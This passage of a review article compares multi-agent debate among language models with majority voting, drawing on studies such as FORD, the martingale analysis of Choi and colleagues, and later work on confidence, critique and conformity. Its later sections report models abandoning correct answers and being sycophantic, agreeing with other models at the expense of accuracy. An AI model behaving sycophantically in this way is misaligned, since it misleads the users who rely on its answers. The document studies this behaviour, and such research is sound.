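| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | PIQA | 10.60% | 89.40% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA | e-CARE | 60.06% | 39.94% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA | PIQA | 67.92% | 32.08% |

Dominance does not measure whether the winner was right. On e-CARE, GPT-4 had a dominance of 92% but was right in only 67% of its disputes with ChatGPT, so it must often have won when it was wrong. Xiong and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to hold their positions and weaker ones to change theirs. Whether this is useful or harmful depends on whether the stronger model is right.

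LLaMA is a partial exception, because ChatGPT gave way to it fairly often even though LLaMA was less accurate and argued badly. LLaMA often wrote little more than that one option was more plausible. Xiong and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's concessions to LLaMA's blunt claims and perhaps to the way OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found a similar loss with more recent models. Three Qwen models of different sizes scored 84.52% when they debated, while the strongest of them scored 87.81% alone.

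### Three models and the missing vote

In the roundtable debates, ChatGPT spoke first, Davinci-003 second and GPT-4 last. They debated whenever they disagreed, for up to nine responses. Their score on PIQA was 86.02% in the published version and 87.21% in the preprint, both above the three models' average of 84.28% but far below GPT-4's 95.21%. Their score on e-CARE was 84.78% in the preprint, about one percentage point below GPT-4 alone.

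GPT-4 was still the most dominant of the three models, but the two weaker ones sometimes led it away from a correct answer and could also outnumber it.

A second roundtable, with ChatGPT-0301 in place of GPT-4, suggests that a model has less influence when it is outnumbered. Davinci-003's dominance was only 7.24% on e-CARE and 4.87% on PIQA, compared with about 46% and 47% when it debated ChatGPT alone. Its accuracy was the same in both settings, but in the roundtable it faced two versions of ChatGPT, which gave the same answer to about 96% of e-CARE questions. This fits later evidence that models tend to conform. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and Satija, 2025), for example, found that they often agree rather than challenge bad reasoning.

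Xiong and colleagues did not report a majority vote, which would have been a natural baseline because three models choosing between two options always produce a majority. Their figures for PIQA nevertheless narrow down what it would have scored. A vote is right when at least two of the three models are right. The only missing overlap is how often Davinci-003 and GPT-4 were both right, which must be between 72.85% and 75.90% given the other figures. A vote would therefore have scored between 85.3% and 88.3%.

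The scores for debate, 86.02% and 87.21%, both fall within this range. A vote might have scored slightly higher or lower, but it would have needed only the three initial answers, while the debate needed up to nine more responses for each disputed question. The roundtable therefore gives no clear evidence that discussion was more accurate than voting. Xiong and colleagues released the models' answers and the debate logs, so other researchers could calculate the exact score for a vote.

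Two models that disagree can't settle the matter by voting, so the debates between pairs need a different comparison. ChatGPT and Davinci-003 disagreed on 17.30% of the e-CARE questions and gave at most six further responses to each of those. Including their two initial answers, they averaged at most about three responses per question. A comparison using similar computation could take a vote among three samples, or ask a third model only about the disputed questions. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the 2.2-point gain on e-CARE came from the arguments. This matters because Zhang and colleagues later found that debate methods often failed to beat self-consistency even when they used much more computation.

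### Speaking order

If a debate favours the better answer, it should not matter much which model speaks first. Xiong and colleagues reversed the speaking order for ChatGPT and Davinci-003 on e-CARE and PIQA and found similar results, with debate still beating both baselines and either model alone. They conclude that FORD is not sensitive to speaking order.

The debates between ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301 give less support for that conclusion. Reversing the speaking order lowered their score only slightly on e-CARE, from 81.95% to 81.81%, but on PIQA it fell from 82.70% to 81.34%. The PIQA drop looks small because the models agreed on most questions. By calculation, they disputed only 103, and settled 87 of these correctly in the original order but 62 in the reverse order. The questions, models and initial answers were the same, so speaking order strongly affected how these disputes ended.

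Davinci-003 was quicker to concede than ChatGPT. In the first two rounds of their debates, INCON fell more after Davinci-003's turn, whichever model had started. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's training for dialogue, which may have made it a slightly better debater. If so, conversational skill could help a model win a debate without making its answer more likely to be right.

### GPT-4 as judge

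Xiong and colleagues thought that weighting every argument equally could let weak ones affect the result too much, so they also had GPT-4 read each debate, summarise it and choose an answer. They instructed GPT-4 to base its conclusion on the debate.

When GPT-4 judged the debates between ChatGPT and Davinci-003, average accuracy rose from 81.63% to 82.29%. Accuracy improved on all seven benchmarks, rising from 78.79% to 80.10% on CommonsenseQA but only from 83.74% to 83.88% on e-CARE, a gain of three questions. For debates between ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301, the average rose from 80.05% to 80.23%.

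GPT-4 had limited opportunity to improve the answers. It never saw the questions on which the debaters had agreed from the start, including those they had both got wrong. Most debates on the remaining questions ended with one side conceding, so the transcript GPT-4 read ended in agreement. GPT-4 could correct a wrong consensus only by siding with an argument that a debater had abandoned.

Xiong and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that a capable judge can make debate more accurate. But GPT-4 was much better at these questions than the models it judged. On PIQA, the judged debates scored 85.15%, ten points below GPT-4's score when it answered the questions alone. The experiment therefore doesn't test the oversight problem, where the judge is weaker than the debaters, but the reverse.

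## The case that voting, not argument, does most of the work

Debating models discuss their answers, but they also produce more of them than a single model does. Researchers who think the extra answers account for most of debate's gain argue that debate should have to beat a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

The simplest way to measure the computation a debate uses is to count responses. Three models that each answer a question and then revise twice produce nine responses, so their debate should be compared with a vote among nine independent answers. Counting tokens is more exact, because a debating model also has to process the other models' responses.

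This challenge followed soon after the first debate experiments. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) credits two earlier studies with raising it. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues) reported that debate did no better than advanced single-model methods and that its results depended heavily on its settings. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single model with a good prompt could sometimes beat a group discussion. Zhang and colleagues added their comparison with self-consistency in 2025. *Debate or Vote* went further than the earlier studies. It measured the contributions of voting and discussion separately and offered a mathematical explanation for the result.

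### Why a vote helps

Suppose that three models answer a question independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. A majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no model has learned anything from another. The advantage grows with the number of voters:

| Independent answers, each right 70% of the time | Chance that the majority is right |
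|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% |

By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when each model is usually wrong. With two options and three models that are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

With more than two options, the right answer does not need the support of half the voters. It only has to be more likely than each of the others. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote will then almost always select it. If there are *K* options, *N* voters and a gap Δ between the probabilities of the right answer and its closest rival, the chance that the vote is right is at least

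1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²), provided that *N* > *K*/Δ².

This result is of little use for small groups. With five voters and four options, the condition holds only if the right answer leads its closest rival by more than 89 percentage points. Choi and colleagues give a second formula for cases where each voter is right more than half the time, but it is also loose. For five voters who are each right 70% of the time, it guarantees a success rate of only 33%, while the exact figure is 83.7%.

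All these calculations assume that the voters err independently. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so real voting improves accuracy less than the table suggests.

### Measuring the vote and the discussion separately

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer each question and took a majority vote before any discussion. The copies then debated and voted again. The gain from voting is the difference in accuracy between a single copy and the first vote, and the gain from discussion is the difference between the two votes.

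The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks with between 100 and 300 questions each. Two tested arithmetic and school mathematics, and two were the medical and formal logic sections of MMLU. The other three were CommonsenseQA; HellaSwag, where the model picked the most plausible continuation of a passage; and HH-RLHF, where it picked which of two responses human raters had preferred. In the debates shown here, every copy of the model read all the other copies' responses over two rounds.

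| Benchmark | Qwen, one copy | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, one copy | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 74.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% | 37.9% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
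| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| **Average** | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |

On average, voting added 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama, and discussion then took away about 3 points from each. Voting also needed only five responses per question, while a two-round debate needed fifteen. A comparison with equal numbers of responses would have given the vote fifteen answers to draw on.

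With Qwen, voting had the higher average only because of the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, debate led by an average of 1.3 points, with four wins and one tie. Most of those leads were small. On formal logic, for example, debate got two more questions right out of 126. With Llama, voting led on five of the seven benchmarks.

Longer debates did worse. Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five, and Llama's from 69.3% to 67.6%. Debates in which a central copy combined the others' responses did worse still, averaging between 57% and 67%.

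The results were similar for stronger models. With a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and a two-round debate scored 94.0%. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on four benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues also found that whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the answers. A model may solve a problem correctly but phrase its answer so that the program misses it. With the scoring method of Du and colleagues, debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told each copy of the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. Part of the advantage that earlier studies found for debate may therefore have come from copies presenting their answers more clearly after a discussion.

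### The martingale theorem

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of a debate between identical copies. Each copy has a count for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the copy's total count. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every copy that gave that answer, including itself. A copy's *belief* in the right answer is the probability that the copy will give that answer.

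The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The copy draws a set of probabilities from this distribution, then uses them to draw an answer. Adding the counts amounts to a Bayesian update, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer is then a *martingale*. A martingale changes at random, but its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. For example, a gambler making a series of fair bets wins or loses money on each one, but the expected change is always zero.

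The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be a copy's belief in the right answer, *S* its total count, *n* the number of answers it reads, and *c* the number of those that are right. Its count for the right answer is *pS*, so after one round

new belief = (*pS* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*).

If the copies it reads have an average belief of *p*, the expected number of right answers among them is *np*. Substituting this for *c* gives

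expected new belief = (*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

For example, suppose there are two options and three identical copies, each with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. Each copy's belief in the right answer is 60%. All three read the same three answers, with these possible results:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |
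| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives an average of exactly 60%. In this example, the debate strengthens whichever answer won the first vote. The right answer wins that vote 64.8% of the time, and in the remaining cases the copies become less likely to give the right answer.

The theorem covers only each copy's accuracy, so the effect on a final vote has to be calculated separately. In the example, a vote is right 64.8% of the time before the debate and about 64.6% of the time after one round. Accuracy falls because a bad first round lowers every copy's belief in the right answer at once.

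The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The copies that a copy reads have, on average, the same belief as the copy itself. This is true if all the copies are identical and read one another's answers. It can fail if each copy reads only some of the others.
- Every answer has the same weight, whoever gives it and however confident they are.
- The copies choose from a fixed list of answers.
- Nothing except the number of copies supporting each answer affects what a copy believes.

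The last assumption is the most contentious because it leaves out the arguments. In this model, a copy cannot notice a mistake in another copy's reasoning or in its own. The theorem therefore shows what would happen if language models responded only to the number of supporters for each answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of the five copies over five rounds, and describe the results as essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy was flat on HellaSwag (79.0% to 78.7%) and medicine (80.2% to 80.2%), but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, so discussion made those answers worse. The arithmetic series starts at 54.0%, far below the 81.4% that a single copy scored. It may begin after a first exchange that had already caused most of the drop.

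They also tried to make debates more likely to end on the correct answer. When a program locked each copy's answer as soon as it was right, five-round debates between copies of Qwen averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the vote. The program needs the answer key, so this result only shows how much debate could gain if copies never gave up a right answer. Two practical versions used the majority answer instead of the key. In one, copies kept their answer if it matched the majority's, and in the other, they sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both versions raised the average of two-round debates from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the vote.

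### Debate compared with working alone

A vote on first answers has one weakness as a comparison. Debating models get a chance to revise, and voters do not. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of revising from the effect of reading other copies' work. They used teams of ten copies, which answered each question and then revised twice under one of three conditions:

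- In *debate*, each copy read the answers and reasons of the other nine.
- In *self-correction*, each copy saw only its own previous answer.
- In the *noise* condition, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems.

Every team ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with larger and less familiar ones, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, together called MMLU-Hard in the paper.

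| Benchmark and model | Debate | Self-correction | Noise | Tokens per question, debate | Tokens per question, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
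| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons and used less than half as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better when given reasoning about unrelated problems than when given relevant arguments. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated reasoning was still competent mathematics, so it may have offered useful examples of method or layout.

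In the reported results, debate scored significantly below the best alternative for Qwen and Ministral on both GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. For Llama, the differences were not significant (p = 0.155 on GSM-Hard and 0.131 on MMLU-Hard).

The exact p-values are doubtful. On GSM-Hard, Llama's self-correction was right and debate wrong in about 20 of 300 cases, and the reverse happened in about 15. The test named in the paper gives a p-value near 0.5 for those counts. The 300 cases also came from three runs on the same 100 questions, so they were not fully independent. These problems don't change the conclusion for Llama, but the smaller differences for other models may be less certain than reported.

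Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is too large to be due to chance. In 100 of the 300 cases, self-correction reached the right answer and debate did not. At least one of the ten copies had started with the right answer in 96 of those 100 cases. Most of the copies had done so in 56, so a majority vote before the debate would have got those right.

Some other gaps depended on the set-up. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited responses on MMLU-Hard to 350 tokens, Ministral scored 40.7% with debate and 67.0% with self-correction. Most of this gap arose because debating copies ran out of tokens before stating an answer, and raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced it to 3.3 points. Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard also disappeared at a higher temperature, where debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%.

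Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mainly because each copy had to read what nine others wrote. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the copies wrote nearly the same amount in both conditions (2,428 and 2,336 tokens). If reading a token costs much less than writing one, the token totals overstate the extra cost of debate. But debate was also less accurate, so it would have been the worse choice even at the same cost.

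Debate's best result among teams of identical copies came from a smaller test with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On 100 questions from MMLU-Hard, ten copies of Qwen3-8B scored 86% with an immediate vote, 87% after self-correction and 90% after debate. Debate used about 21,500 tokens per question and self-correction about 13,200. At about 1,500 tokens per answer, a vote among 14 copies would have used about as many tokens as the debate, but Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test this. On GSM-Hard, the same model scored 72.0% after debate, slightly below the immediate vote.

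### Mixing different models

Defenders of debate can reply that these experiments mostly used copies of one model, while even Zhang and colleagues favour mixing different ones.

The martingale theorem does not apply to individual models in a group of mixed ability, because a weak model tends to improve after reading stronger ones and a strong model tends to get worse after reading weaker ones. Choi and colleagues show that the group's combined belief can still be a martingale if every model reads all the others and all have the same total count. In their model, then, differences in ability alone are not enough to make debate helpful.

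Debate between different models helps in this setting if the better model is also harder to persuade. In an invented example, one model has a 90% belief in the right answer, another has 50%, and each reads both answers. If both have a total count of 10, one round moves their expected beliefs to 86.7% and 53.3%, and the average stays at 70%. If the stronger model has a total count of 20 and the weaker one a total of 2, the stronger model's belief changes less, and the average rises to 74.1%. With those totals reversed, the average falls to 65.9%.

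Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two mixed teams, each with five copies of one model and five of another, and debate scored below self-correction in three of the four tests. The exception was a team of Llama and Ministral on GSM-Hard, which scored 62% with debate and 50% with self-correction. At the start, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer on only 54% of the questions. Choosing among those first answers could therefore have scored at most 54%, so the team must have found some right answers during the debate. This is strong evidence that discussion can sometimes produce right answers that a vote cannot, though it comes from a single run on 100 questions. On MMLU-Hard, the same team scored 48.0% with debate and 54.5% with self-correction.

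The debate on GSM-Hard used about 20,900 tokens per question, compared with 9,300 for self-correction. A larger vote among the same two models might have produced more correct answers with the same number of tokens, but Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test this. ReConcile also lacks such a comparison, because its votes with a matching number of calls used only ChatGPT.

Giving copies of one model different roles is an easier way to add variety. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to act as a doctor, a mathematician or a programmer, among other roles. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, the best debate scored 89.0% and the vote 93.7%.

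### More varied answers and better confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that the martingale theorem holds for ordinary debates between identical copies of a model, and they try to change the conditions it depends on.

The first change is to start the debate with more varied answers, by sampling ten and picking five that include as many different ones as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama-3.1-8B.

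This selection discards information that a vote would use. If seven of the ten answers are A and the others are B, C and D, the five selected answers will include only two As, so A's share falls from 70% to 40%. The models then have to make up for that loss by recognising good reasoning.

Other researchers filter the messages that models exchange. According to Zhu and colleagues, Estornell and Liu (2024) remove redundant answers during the debate so that the initial majority does not dominate. The theorem no longer applies, because the evidence each model receives no longer depends on how many models support each answer. But filtering isn't necessarily an improvement. In the example with three copies at 60%, counting each distinct answer only once would lower the expected belief to about 59%. Filtering can help only if models also judge the arguments they read.

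Zhu and colleagues' second change is to have each model state its confidence from 0 to 10. They first train models to give high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones, and then train them to use one another's confidence when revising their answers. They prove that if more confident answers are more often right, and models give them more weight, expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round, a process mathematicians call a *submartingale*.

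If each right answer in the earlier example adds 0.8 to a copy's count and each wrong answer adds 0.5, the expected belief after one round is 61.7% instead of 60%. The gain depends entirely on the link between confidence and accuracy, which can be very weak without training. When Bertalanič and Fortuna asked Qwen2.5-7B for its confidence on GSM-Hard, its stated confidence averaged 99.1 out of 100 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong.

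Zhu and colleagues tested both changes on six benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate, five copies and five rounds | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both changes | 76.0% | 70.8% |

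Confidence contributed more to the gain from debate than variety in the starting answers did. In ordinary debates, the number of different starting answers was barely correlated with the gain (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

These gains have not been shown to hold at equal compute. The vote used five responses, while a debate with both changes used thirty: ten candidates and four rounds of revision by five copies. The debating models also had extra training. Zhu and colleagues did not compare them with a vote weighted by the same trained confidence, which could use that information without any discussion.

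Some models learned during training to skip the discussion and output only a final answer, which also raises doubts about how much the discussion contributed. Zhu and colleagues discouraged this by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". But a model can produce these phrases without engaging with an argument, so they are weak evidence that it did.

### Training models to use criticism

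*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the assumption that models only count supporters by adding a term for *private critique*, which represents what a model concludes from examining the arguments. The model adds counts for the answers it reads, and then adds counts of its own to the answers it finds convincing.

Critique helps if it gives the right answer a larger share than the model's existing belief does. Let *m* be the total count that critique adds and *b* the expected part that goes to the right answer. The advantage of critique is δ = *b* − *mp*. If reading the others' answers adds *n* to the count, the expected belief after one round is

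*p* + δ / (*S* + *m* + *n*).

Suppose a copy of the model has a 60% belief in the right answer and a total count of 10. It reads three answers, which add 3 to the count, and critique adds another 2, of which 1.6 goes to the right answer. At the existing belief of 60%, the right answer would have received only 1.2 of those 2, so δ = 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the expected belief rises by 0.4/15 to 62.7%. If critique is no better than the existing belief, δ is zero and the expected belief stays the same, as in the martingale, and if critique is worse, debate lowers accuracy.

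The gains shrink with each round because the total count keeps growing. The copies also give more similar answers as they read the same material, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why debates often improve for a round or two and then decline.

Their training method is designed to make δ positive. A model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program selects two of them. In the more successful version of the method, the two solutions have different final answers. The model reads both and answers again, and it is rewarded if its new answer is right. A comparison model is trained in a similar way, but on single solutions rather than pairs.

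Liu and colleagues tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems: MATH500 and three sets from the AMC and AIME competitions. Five copies answered each problem and then revised once. These are the average scores:

| Base model and training | Vote among five | Debate, ten responses | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training | 32.8% | 33.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, debate training | 34.1% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
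| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 52.8% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, debate training | 54.2% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 54.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, debate training | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

The larger vote used 32 answers on the competition problems and four on MATH500. With ordinary training, debate scored about the same as a vote among five answers. After debate training, it scored 1.7 to 4.9 points higher than that vote, so the models had learned to benefit from reading other solutions.

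A fair comparison with debate would need a vote among about ten answers, which Liu and colleagues do not report. For the trained 8B model, such a vote would probably score between 56.7% and 65.0%, a range that includes debate's 61.6%. MATH500 gives a clearer indication because its larger vote used only four answers, compared with debate's ten responses. That vote scored 88.4%, and debate scored 88.2%. Debate training also raised the 8B model's score in the larger vote from 58.0% to 65.0%, so users could benefit from the training without running debates.

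## What agreement between models does and does not show

A vote and a debate both end with an answer that several models support, and users may trust the answer because of that support. The more often the models would also agree on a wrong answer, the weaker the reason for that trust.

Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of the questions and both are wrong on 9%, so an answer they share is right about 84% of the time. If the second model copies the first, they agree on every question, but their shared answers are right only 70% of the time. The result is the same if both models learned identical mistakes in training.

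Models may agree after a debate because a better argument corrected one model's mistake, or because one model adopted the answer of another that sounded confident or kept repeating it. They may also have agreed from the start, sometimes on a shared error. The final answers look the same in each case, so experimenters have to compare them with earlier answers or vary what the models read to find out which happened.

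### Giving up a right answer

An early experiment, *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023), tested how easily ChatGPT would abandon a correct answer. It used questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly. A second copy of ChatGPT wrote a solution that led to a wrong answer, then played a user who believed it. The two copies discussed each question twice, with a different side opening each time. Each discussion lasted two rounds, and its stated goal was to find the right answer. A discussion failed if both sides settled on a wrong answer.

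| Benchmark | Failed when ChatGPT opened | Failed when the "user" opened | Failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 19.5% | 4.2% | 22.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.0% | 12.3% | 41.6% |
| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | 37.8% | 63.2% | 79.2% |

ChatGPT has two chances to fail in the last column, so that column overstates the risk in any one discussion. The first two columns show that speaking order had a large effect, and that the direction of the effect varied by benchmark.

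Low confidence does not explain most of these failures. Wang and colleagues measured ChatGPT's confidence by sampling nine answers to each question. ChatGPT still failed at least once on 35.1% of the GSM8K questions where all nine answers were right. GPT-4 failed less often, but still at a considerable rate. Because every discussion began with a correct answer from ChatGPT, the experiment could only measure harm, not how often the same readiness to concede corrects a mistake.

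Wynn and Satija had models debate starting from their own first answers, so accuracy could rise or fall. They formed ten groups of three debaters from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

| Benchmark | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0 | 10 | none | 8.0 points |
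| MMLU | 3 | 7 | 5.6 points | 12.0 points |
| GSM8K | 6 | 4 | 4.4 points | 6.8 points |

Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. Overall, the models changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and most answers that were wrong at the start stayed wrong.

A model with the right answer was most likely to drop it when neither of the others agreed. This can be reasonable, because if the models are usually right, an outnumbered model is probably the one that is wrong, and it has no way to identify the exceptions. Wynn and Satija also told the models that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

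### How much of this is sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement at the expense of accuracy. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied it in five-round debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3-70B, and mixtures of the two. For questions on which the models first disagreed and at least one was right, they counted how often the debate failed to end with every model giving the right answer. With two models and no judge, this happened 55% to 63% of the time on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA. With three models, the ranges were 27% to 37% and 43% to 52%. These figures include debates that ended with the models still divided, so they overstate how often a wrong answer won.

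Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each model's sycophancy from 0 to 100. Across the groups tested on CommonsenseQA, the score correlated at 0.902 with how often models abandoned correct answers. But the two measures overlap, because a model that drops a correct answer to match another's, without giving its own reasons, raises both.

Changing the models' instructions tests the effect of sycophancy more directly. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from one that told a model to disagree whenever accuracy required it to one that told it to please the others. When two copies of Qwen debated CommonsenseQA questions, they scored between 81.98% and 83.87%, with the lowest score when both were told to please. Sycophancy therefore made a difference of about two points. A single copy working alone scored 85.50%, higher than debate with any pair of prompts tested.

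Models can also conform when they read very little of one another's work. Bertalanič and Fortuna studied teams of ten copies and found that copies adopted the most common answer at rates of up to 85.5%. The rates were already high when each copy read the work of only two others.

Some of the answers a model changes after seeing other models' positions would have changed anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares GPT-4o's answers after it saw other models' positions with its answers after it reconsidered alone. On MMLU-Pro, it changed 2,436 answers after seeing the positions, and 55.1% of those also changed when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer. A stricter measure counts only answers that GPT-4o kept when it reconsidered alone. Of 3,277 such answers, it switched 960 (29.3%) to another model's answer after seeing the positions.

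Models changed their answers only about four percentage points more often when they saw the others' full reasoning as well as their positions. Knowing the others' answers therefore accounted for more of the changes than reading their arguments did. This comparison covers all changes, not just improvements.

Deference can also raise accuracy when the other model is better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of models debated which of two responses was better. When Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, debated each of three much stronger models, the final decisions were 29 to 32 points more accurate than the first-round decisions. Pairs of similar ability gained at most 5 points. The weak model may have understood the arguments or just copied the answer. Part of the gain may also be an artefact, because the software replaced any first verdict it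 could not read with "A" and kept no record of how often it did so.

### Opinions that survive a debate

More recent models changed their answers much less in debates about opinions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 international survey questions that have no answer key, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. The committees of two or three models consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or a mixture of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

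Each model first chose an option and explained its position. The models then exchanged four replies in debates between two models, or five along each chain of replies in committees of three. Some replies were written under a friendly instruction to seek common ground, some under a hostile instruction to test the other model's position and not agree without a substantive reason, and some with no instruction about tone. With each reply, the model reported how strongly it agreed with the message it was answering.

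Tone had a large effect on these reports. Depending on the committee, models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. But their answers to the survey questions hardly changed. Qian found that models chose the same option in their first and last answers in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

A model can agree with another model's message without changing its own answer. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys. Terra objected to Inkling's claims that university suits everyone and is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the criticism and revised its explanation, but kept the same answer.

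Many of the models in these comparisons had agreed from the start, so they had no reason to change. Qian therefore ran a further experiment, privately instructing one model to oppose the other's conclusion. The other model reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of its replies but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

A model's own earlier text may explain part of this firmness. Before stating an answer, Qwen gave an average probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. Once that answer was part of the discussion it was reading, the probability was 93.0%. A model may therefore keep an answer without having strong reasons for it.

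Qian's results can be compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, whose OpenAI models ended nearly every debate in agreement, because the two studies count different things. On e-CARE, ChatGPT and Davinci-003 disagreed on 367 of 2,122 questions. If one model switched to the other's answer each time, the pair would have changed 367 of their 4,244 answers and kept the other 91%, which is close to Qian's figures.

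The debates also differed. The earlier study used questions with right answers, so a model could discover that it had made a factual or logical mistake, and each debate stopped as soon as the models agreed. Qian's debates continued for a set number of replies and did not require a joint answer. Qian's models were also about three years newer and reasoned before replying. Qian did not test questions with right answers, so it is unclear whether these newer models are harder to talk out of a correct answer.

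### Errors the models already share

When ChatGPT and Davinci-003 gave the same answer to an e-CARE question before any debate, that answer was wrong about 13% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 5% of the time.

The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation between errors, written *ρ*. To calculate it, researchers record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. The correlation between two judges is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same questions. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*,

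effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

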